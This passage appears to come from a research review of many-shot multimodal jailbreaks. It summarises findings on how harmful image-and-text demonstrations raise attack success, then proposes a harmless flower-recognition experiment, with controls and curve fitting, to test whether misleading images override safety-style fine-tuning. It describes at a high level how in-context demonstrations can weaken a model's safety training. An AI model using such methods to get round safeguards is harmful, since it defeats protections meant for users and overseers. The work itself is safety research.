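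The safety results for image-and-text demonstrations follow the same trend as those for text. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* varied the number, share and strength of harmful demonstrations, and attacks succeeded more often with stronger ones. Its Bayesian explanation treats a stronger demonstration as stronger evidence. However, a steady rise in success rates is compatible with many curves, and it doesn't show how much the images contribute when text accompanies them.

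Extra images do not automatically strengthen an attack. *DMN* (2026) reports a control experiment in which two existing single-image attacks were almost equally effective whether the same image appeared 1, 10 or 20 times.

### An experiment with misleading images

No one appears to have published a power law in the number of misleading images alone. To look for one, researchers could take an open image-and-text model that recognises flower species and fine-tune it to answer "unknown" whenever it sees a flower, as a harmless stand-in for safety training. They would then fill prompts with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 flower photographs, each with its correct name, and end each prompt with a new photograph. At each length, they would measure the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct name, using names that are a single token.

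Isolating the effect of the images would require several comparisons. Giving the same names without photographs would show how much the text contributes, and pairing the photographs with the wrong names would show whether their content matters. Repeating a single pair would test whether varied examples have more effect than copies. Using unrelated photographs would measure the effect of prompt length, which could be considerable, since *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) found that image-and-text models are easily distracted in both short and long contexts.

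The researchers could fit the power law, the Bayesian curve and a logistic curve to the NLL for prompts with up to 64 examples, then use each to predict it at 128 and 256. They should also publish curves for single photographs to check whether averaging produced the curve's shape.

A nearest-average classifier is a useful baseline. If every support picture is unaltered but has a false label, such as cats labelled as dogs and dogs as cats, adding more pictures reduces the variance of the class averages as 1/n without shifting them in any particular direction. For a smooth measure such as NLL, the average gap to the limit should then also shrink as 1/n, as in the sampling-error part of the one-head attention model. An exponent far from 1 in the flower experiment would suggest that the model does something other than simple averaging.

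The two open models in the 2024 tests did not learn from image examples, so the researchers would first have to check that their chosen model does.
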